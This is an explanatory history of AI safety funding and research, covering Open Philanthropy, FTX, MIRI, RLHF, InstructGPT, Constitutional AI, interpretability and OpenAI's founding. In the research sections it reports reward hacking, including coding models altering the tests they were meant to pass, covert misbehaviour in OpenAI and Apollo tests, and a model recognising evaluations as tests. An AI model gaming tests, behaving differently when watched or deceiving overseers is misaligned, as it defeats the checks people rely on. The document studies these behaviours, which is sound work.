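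### Open Philanthropy's first large grants

For several years after the competition, Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor to AI safety. In 2026 a forum user compiled a dataset on the field's history that includes annual totals for Open Philanthropy's grants. The table compares the first three totals with the largest grant of each year.

| Year of award | Total | Largest grant | Share of total |
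|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million | FLI, $1.19 million | 100% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $5.56 million | 85% |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | OpenAI, $30 million | 69% |

These totals agree well with the individual grants. riceissa (2017), an online list of Open Philanthropy's grants up to August 2017, has only the FLI grant under AI risk for 2015 and five grants worth $6.55 million for 2016. The AI risk grants it lists for 2017 add up to $35.96 million. A $3.75 million grant to MIRI later that year brings the sum to $39.7 million, which leaves about $3.5 million of the 2017 total for other grants in the last months of the year.

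The steep rise in the totals therefore reflects one large decision each year. The dataset also makes the rise steeper by counting multi-year grants entirely in the year of the award. OpenAI was to receive its $30 million over three years. Without that grant, the 2017 total would have been about $13 million, still twice the 2016 figure.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, although the dataset lists the term as two years. Open Philanthropy had been studying how philanthropists build new research fields, and had found that those who succeeded very often paid for academic centres. It expected a well-funded centre at a major university to make AI safety a recognised part of machine learning and easier for researchers to enter.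 It later renewed the grant with almost $12 million for another five years.

The OpenAI grant was much harder to classify. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory, about a year old, that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It had asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement in which it would give $30 million in general support and its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) states openly that the case for the grant rested mainly on this partnership.

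Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, an organisation at the forefront of AI development would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly at the forefront. A role at either would let it push for alignment research, learn where the technology was heading and respond to unforeseen events.

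Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, along with an earlier disagreement about OpenAI's plan to distribute AI widely. About 70% of the year's "AI safety" money went into the general budget of OpenAI, which mostly did other research. Whether the grant should count as safety funding depends on what Karnofsky could achieve on OpenAI's board.

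Open Philanthropy's next very large grant was for policy work. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Muehlhauser (2019), who investigated the grant, announced it in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) argues that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority. A race for superiority could make accidents more likely or tempt a government to strike first. Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have advisers who took such risks seriously, though it worried that the new centre might attract regulation too early. It made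 two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million and named Open Philanthropy as its main funder.

### FTX's money and its collapse

In February 2022 a second very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. He was the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey by a member of the community, estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, and that Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in all of 2023. The 2026 dataset has only $18.7 million from FTX because its compiler counted only grants to named recipients.

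FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund shut down. Recipients then had to return many of the donations they had received after 11 August. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company reclaim some of the payments it made shortly before it failed and share the money among its creditors. A small research group could therefore have to return a salary budget it had already begun to spend.

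FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, far more than it gave to all the safety charities together. In 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold the shares to help repay FTX's creditors.

No single donor replaced FTX. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023 and was the second-largest donor after Open Philanthropy. Several small grantmakers also started up. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the commitments of four of them at $8.5–9.7 million for that year, some of it for other causes, but left unclear how much of the money was new.

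AI companies also paid for safety research from their own budgets. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* multiplies the number of safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, by their average salary and doubles the result to cover other costs. This gives about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The true figure is probably higher, because companies spend heavily on computing power and the doubling is based on the accounts of two non-profits.

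### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

According to the 2026 dataset, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That year's public money came mainly from Britain and the United States. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models in April, and the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million research programme, a quarter of it funded by Open Philanthropy.

Whether these sums overtook private giving depends on how the dataset counts money. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, each with a year, an actor, an amount if any, a source and a rating of the compiler's confidence. The grants total $764 million. The compiler keeps donors' annual totals in a separate series to avoid counting the same money twice, and also separates investments and pledges.

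The main weakness of this method is that the dataset includes only what its compiler collected. The compiler admits this and says the search was much more thorough for recent years than for early ones, so some of the apparent growth comes from better records. The problem affects donors unequally because large public programmes are easier to find than hundreds of private grants. Open Philanthropy's individual grants in the dataset add up to $177 million, but its annual totals add up to about $305 million, so a comparison based on individual grants leaves out a large part of the biggest donor's giving.

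Even on that basis, philanthropic funding was larger over the whole period, at about $415 million against $339 million from governments. The claim is stronger for 2023 alone, when Britain's £100 million was worth about $125 million and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $76 million. But the British figure was a budget for an unstated number of years. The dataset's sums for Canada and Australia, which began to pay only after 2023, also cover several years, five for Canada and four for Australia. Comparing such sums with a donor's grants for a single year makes governments look more generous than they were.

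Governments probably announced more new money in 2023 than philanthropists gave, but there is little sign that they stayed ahead. On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and divided its work into 13 funds that accept money from several donors, though Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of it. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from 2026, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, counting only its public grants. That is more than all the government money in the dataset. The digest's figures are often best guesses, and one of the two funds it counts also covers other catastrophic risks, but its estimate is far higher than government spending in any single year.

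### One donor and the research agenda

If one donor pays for most of a field, that donor's opinions can decide which ideas researchers pursue. Benjamin Todd, who had helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argued this in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. More than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice, and organisations that Good Ventures supported often got 80% of their funds from it. Todd guessed that organisations doing kinds of work it declined to support could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to win a grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. His examples included most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents that MIRI had pursued, and many think tanks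 outside the United States that did not want to appear under American influence.

Todd was writing to persuade other donors to give, but Open Philanthropy's own grants support his account. In 2016 it gave MIRI only $500,000, because it had strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda and found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. The next year it gave OpenAI sixty times as much. It also gave the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, $1.87 million as an "exit grant" to keep it running for about a year. Funds that looked independent could also depend on Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individual researchers, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

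The usual reply to concerns about the narrow group of donors is that few others would have paid, and the 2016 CHAI grant is good evidence for this. Russell had about $340,000 from the FLI competition, $280,000 from an American defence research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from a British foundation, most of which he had already assigned. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who would consider providing it soon.

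Open Philanthropy did not always push the field towards one approach. It welcomed the variety of the 2015 winners because it thought nobody could yet know which research would matter. Its doubts about MIRI also eased, and in 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

The reply that nobody else would pay explains how the dependence arose but does not remove it. A researcher with only one possible donor has more reason to propose work that donor will like, even if the donor is open-minded and never asks for anything. It is hard to measure how often this happened, because there is no record of the proposals researchers didn't write. The reply also became weaker once Tallinn, FTX and several governments started funding the research.

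By 2025 the concentration had, if anything, increased. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's $400 million at roughly 70% of the year's total, though its list leaves out government money. It forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion in 2026, but that its share will fall to a little over half because other donors' giving is growing faster. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is on course to direct about $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, may give $250 million. Its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, so researchers who want to depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna may come to depend on the value of a company whose systems they study.

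## How the research moved from theory to experiments on language models

In 2014 most technical work on AI safety was mathematics about machines that nobody knew how to build. By 2024 most of it was experiments on language models, neural networks that are trained to predict text and can then answer questions, write and program. Burden links the change to deep learning, which gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like and so encouraged experiments.

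### MIRI's mathematics of ideal agents

MIRI announced its research agenda on 23 December 2014, ten days before the San Juan conference. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers on subjects such as corrigibility, decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. The agenda's original title was "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI later added "Agent Foundations" to the title to acknowledge that the agenda was one approach among several.

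In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They thought testing could never settle these questions. As an example, they described researchers who used a program to evolve a design for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this trick, and a machine smarter than its designers could find much stranger ones. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal account of the problem an intelligent system solves and of why a given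 design should be expected to solve it.

MIRI said it hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that would follow every possible sequence of moves to its end and work backwards to the best one. No computer can search all those sequences, but without Shannon's idea it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program.

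Much of the work was about idealised agents. In the standard theory of a perfect learner, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, the learner is outside the world. It receives one bit of information at a time and predicts the next, giving more weight to simpler explanations. A real machine is part of the world it predicts, and nobody had an equally good theory for that case.

Decision theory, another part of the agenda, is the study of what an ideal agent should choose. The difficult cases are those where other agents can predict its choice or are copies of it. MIRI's Andrew Critch studied programs that can read each other's code and play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. He proved that a wide range of such programs with limited computing resources can cooperate without being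 exploitable.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. Before running a calculation, a reasoner can't know whether the answer is 3 or 7, but its probabilities for the two answers should add up to at most 1. After seeing many digits of π, it should also guess that 3 and 8 occur equally often, although nobody has proved this. In a review of MIRI's 2015 work, Malo Bourgon (2016) reported that the researchers had found one algorithm that met the first requirement and another that met the second, but that the two approaches seemed incompatible. In September 2016 MIRI announced a single algorithm that met both, but it was far too slow for practical use. MIRI had made only limited progress on corrigibility, the part of the agenda closest to the practical problem of switching a machine off.

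Many machine-learning researchers could not see how to apply these results to the systems they were building. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had outside academics, including seven computer science professors, review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the work had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other technical research. A year later the head of its technical AI safety work estimated that this research had about a 10% chance of proving very helpful. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He thought MIRI's distance from universities and its unusual way of writing could explain only part of academics' lack of interest, since they had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, including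 corrigibility.

Soares and Fallenstein had anticipated part of this criticism. They agreed that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, but argued that theory should come first where a mistake could cost lives. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that this was possible. He thought safety and capability had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Most of the field later worked the way he recommended.

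MIRI moved partly in that direction. Its *New paper* (July 2016) announced a second agenda, on systems that learn from data, to take up about half of its researchers' time. In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy. By then foundational work had become a small part of the field. In the 2026 dataset on the field's history, foundations and strategy account for 67% of recorded events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 onwards, although the earlier figure is based on only nine events.

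### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described the dangers of AI in terms already familiar in machine learning. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), was about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They mentioned superintelligence mainly to explain why they would not discuss it. They thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. Their main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

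Two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" arise when designers give a cleaning robot the wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through the room, which is a negative side effect. If it earns reward when it sees no mess, it may switch off its cameras or cover the mess with something it can't see through. This is reward hacking, in which the robot gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

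Scalable oversight concerns objectives that designers can state but that are impractical to check often. For example, a robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray mobile phone. It could always ask whether anyone has lost the object, but people would soon tire of answering, so it has to learn the right behaviour from a few answers.

The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is correct. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without trying anything disastrous. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions that differ from those in training. For example, behavior that is safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

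"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned a general worry about side effects into research tasks. Designers could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but they cannot list everything it might break. They could penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop changes that other people make. They could compare the room with what it would have been if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not always harmless, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They could also penalise the robot for having influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes scores very low on this measure, because the robot can only press it or not. The penalty could also lead the robot to smash the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

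Researchers could test each of these proposals in a small simulation. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the 2016 paper a landmark, describes one such test from the collection AI Safety Gridworlds. In the test, an agent has to travel from one place to another without changing its surroundings in a way it cannot reverse.

The underlying worry was the same as before. A robot that hides dirt from its own cameras is similar to the vacuum cleaner in the San Juan priorities document, which dumps dirt so that it can clean it up again. But while Russell and his co-authors had covered law, economics and mathematical proof, Amodei and his colleagues kept to reward functions and training data and proposed experiments for each problem. A doctoral student in machine learning could work on the list without holding any opinion about superintelligence. However, a method that works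 on a simple robot may fail on a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it. Amodei and his colleagues expected these problems to become more important as AI improved, and reward hacking did. By 2025 developers were reporting that their coding models sometimes altered the tests they were supposed to pass.

### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both worked on that paper, soon helped to develop a method that addressed both wrong objectives and the amount of human oversight needed. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, a number that a formula computes. This works well in a game that keeps score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write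 a good formula for this task, but people recognise a scrambled egg when they see one. Having a person score everything the robot does would be impractical, because such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

Christiano and his colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people about a small sample of the behaviour and trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict their answers. The method later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works as a loop:

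1. The system acts, and the software picks out two video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't compare them.
3. The researchers adjust the reward model so that its scores fit all the choices people have made so far.
4. The system trains to earn a high score from the reward model. Its behaviour changes, which supplies new clips to compare.

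The reward model gives clip A a total reward r_A and clip B a total reward r_B. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two rewards into a prediction:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))*

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2)) is about 0.73. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

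The researchers fit the model by lowering its total penalty for poor predictions over all the comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, this is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. People sometimes make mistakes, so Christiano and his colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. The model therefore never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence, which limits how much one careless answer can distort it.

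In the best-known result from "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. It learned this from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and, because they had no score for backflips, judged success by watching the videos. Tasks with a known score, which the researchers hid from the system, provide better evidence. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the system to perform nearly as well as it did when trained on the true score. Most of this feedback came from contractors who had read only a sentence or two about each task.

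Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In one driving game, training on human feedback led to better play than training on the true score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level. The method was cheap, at an estimated $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage for each Atari experiment.

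The experiments also showed that a system can exploit a learned reward just as it can exploit a badly written one. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, one system playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. New comparisons during training helped prevent this. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with human demonstrations on nine games. Their system played better than any human on two of them without access to the games' scores, but they again found cases of reward hacking.

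### InstructGPT

Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to text, starting with narrow tasks such as summarising. The method's largest early success came in 2022 with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories.

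Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called this mismatch a failure of alignment and set out to correct it. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of many more requests. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect data for a reward model. The researchers then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

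Because a language model can also exploit a reward model, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when the new model moved away from the version that had only imitated the contractors. If the new model makes an answer ten times as likely as the earlier version did, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3, multiplied by a constant they choose. An unusual answer therefore needs a much higher reward to offset the penalty.

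The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest one, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of how to follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

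The people who judged these answers had also supplied the training data, which might have favoured InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors who had taken no part in the training, and these contractors' preferences were about the same. The gains in safety were less clear. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, about the same amount when they gave no such instruction, and much more when they asked for toxic text. It was no less biased than GPT-3. The researchers had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and left for later work the question of when a model should refuse a request. InstructGPT also accepted a false premise when it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered several theories.

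OpenAI's researchers also said openly whose preferences they had used. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They followed instructions that the researchers had written, and the requests came mainly from OpenAI's customers. By Burden's definition, a model trained this way is aligned with that group of people, not with humanity as a whole.

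InstructGPT is now a historical system, but versions of its method are standard throughout the industry. By a keyword count in the 2026 dataset, the number of papers a year on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Many developers have simplified the procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes several alternatives, including direct preference optimization, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers, so people don't have to compare responses.

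### Constitutional AI and interpretability

RLHF needs many human judgements, and judging harmful text is unpleasant. In December 2022 researchers at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many of these judgements with a short list of written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and revises it. The researchers train the model on the revised answers. The model then picks the answer in each of many pairs that better fits a principle, and these choices replace human comparisons about harm. People still supply the comparisons about helpfulness. Anthropic found that this model was less harmful than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and less evasive, since it tended to explain its objections instead of simply refusing.

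The method changes who decides what counts as good behaviour. InstructGPT relied on thousands of separate judgements by contractors, whereas a constitution is a text that outsiders can read and criticise. However, a company still writes it, and the model may misinterpret it. Anthropic still uses the approach and published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", from December 2024, similarly trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a version of this training had made covert misbehaviour about 30 times rarer in their tests but had not eliminated it.

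All these methods reward a model for its answers, and a good answer reveals little about how the model produced it. Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside the network. In March 2020 Chris Olah, a co-author of the "Concrete Problems" paper who was then at OpenAI, began a series of articles called "Circuits" with several colleagues. They studied a network that recognises images and argued that people can understand its parts and the connections between them. For example, they traced the connections of a unit that responded to cars and found that it drew on units that responded to windows in the upper part of an image and wheels in the lower part.

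This was slow work on a few units in a fairly small network, and some units were hard to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, so its activity alone did not show which of these was in the image. Much of the later research has aimed at separating such mixtures. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of more specific features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned this feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any question. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps a model took to reach its answers.

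By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability to check models before release. In May it published a technique that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The technique indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised 16% to 26% of its benchmark conversations as tests, compared with fewer than 1% of conversations with real users. If this is correct, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. These are the company's own results. Researchers still cannot fully explain how any large language model works.

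### The charge that RLHF sped up the race

RLHF is probably the most widely used result of alignment research, and some people in the safety community regret its development. They argue that GPT-3 was difficult for ordinary people to use, and that RLHF turned this kind of model into a product. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method as InstructGPT, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought in the money and competition that safety researchers had wanted to avoid. These critics believe that alignment researchers helped to shorten the time available to make AI safer.

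The InstructGPT results give this charge considerable support. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in its size. For the largest InstructGPT model, this stage of training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than building larger models. They had also worked on the most marketable part of alignment first, since their models learned to follow instructions before they learned to refuse dangerous ones.

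RLHF mostly brings out abilities a model already has, which is one reply to the charge. Early versions of InstructGPT even performed worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, a loss its developers called an "alignment tax" and later reduced. But this does not answer the charge, which is about investment and competition, because investors respond to what people can do with a system, and RLHF greatly increased that.

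Christiano made a stronger reply in January 2023. He argued that companies could have made useful chatbots without RLHF, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thought that if the method had been held back, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then rushed in more suddenly once they noticed. He was defending his own work, as a co-author of both the 2017 and the 2022 papers, but the InstructGPT results partly support him. The contractors preferred models trained only to imitate good answers over GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples to follow, though they liked the models trained with RLHF better still. A commercial chatbot was therefore likely to appear even without RLHF, which probably made it better and brought it forward, though nobody can say whether by months or by years.

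The charge is hard to avoid for any safety method that companies adopt voluntarily. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax because developers might otherwise prefer unaligned systems. A method that has a low alignment tax and pleases customers will spread quickly, but it will also make the systems more profitable.

Defenders also say that RLHF was worthwhile because later methods depend on it. Ouyang and colleagues described it as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people, and thought that experience with real users would show which techniques worked. They acknowledged that their experiments did not address the problems specific to such systems. RLHF relies on people to judge which of two answers is better, which they will often be unable to do when a system knows much more than they do.

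## Safety teams inside the AI companies

Much of the research on language models came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Founders of all three companies had warned early on that advanced AI could be very dangerous. They set out to build it because they thought that somebody would do so anyway and that people who took the danger seriously should be among the leaders. Open Philanthropy accepted a version of this argument when it funded OpenAI in 2017.

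A safety team inside an AI company can study the newest models before outsiders see them, and can sometimes change how the company trains them. But its members work for executives who also have to satisfy investors and customers, and who can overrule the team or close it.

### DeepMind and its ethics board

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's main early investor, had told the Singularity Summit in 2009 that his biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an account of the two companies' struggle for control.

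Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for $600 million. The sale reportedly depended on Google's creating an ethics board to oversee the work, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, which could not say what this meant in practice. Little more became public. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the board and what it discussed, but got only one answer on the record. In January 2016, Demis Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was an internal body and discussed confidential matters.

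Because of the secrecy, nobody outside the company can name a decision the board changed. This doesn't prove that the board was idle, since a company has good reasons to keep unreleased research private. DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had failed to get it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a current AGI Safety Council that works to guard against extreme risks from future systems. Legg leads the council, so it is also an internal body.

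DeepMind's technical safety work is much easier to judge, because the researchers published it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI described how to build learning agents that do not learn to resist interruption. The company's safety researchers later created the AI Safety Gridworlds. By 2024 the teams working on severe harms had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted.

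These researchers had little say over what Google did with the technology. Alex Turner, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, later resigned. He said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the American military use its models for almost any purpose.

### The founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI because they did not want Google to control the most advanced AI. Musk testified in 2026 that he had once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). Musk was describing a private conversation to support his own lawsuit, but he expressed the same fear of Google in messages from the time.

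Many of those messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and emails that OpenAI released in its own defence. The selection is therefore partial, but the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world.

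A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide how to do so when the answer was not obvious. For the five, he proposed Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He also advised delaying a planned letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

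Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, so he told them to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. He gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI said it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors during its years as a non-profit, Fortune (2024) reported.

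OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole team, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI needed the best people in the world to avoid defeat.

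The founders also disagreed in private with what many people took the company's name to mean. In January 2016 an acquaintance warned Musk that publishing everything would not make AI safe and could make it more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the Google researcher whom Musk had recruited to lead the science, largely agreed. He replied that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. In his view, "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

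### Control and money, 2017–18

The non-profit plan became harder to sustain as the experiments grew. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that the smallest computer cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. The next month he asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Brockman proposed that the organization become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project, for which he wrote question marks instead of a date. According to Brockman, Musk agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure.

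OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would run the company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and said that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected his influence to fall as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him that this would let him become a dictator over AGI if he chose to, which was what they had founded OpenAI to prevent. They also did not understand why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motive. They said they should have raised the question of control earlier, but had been thinking about what their own shares would be worth.

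Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. They agreed to keep it a non-profit for the moment. Altman told Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy disliked the for-profit plan and might give more money if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

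In January 2018 OpenAI's founders considered selling a digital currency to the public. Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about it, and Musk then rejected the idea because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Brockman wrote that the founders had been coming to the same view, so the safety team's objections may have influenced the decision, but how much is unknown.

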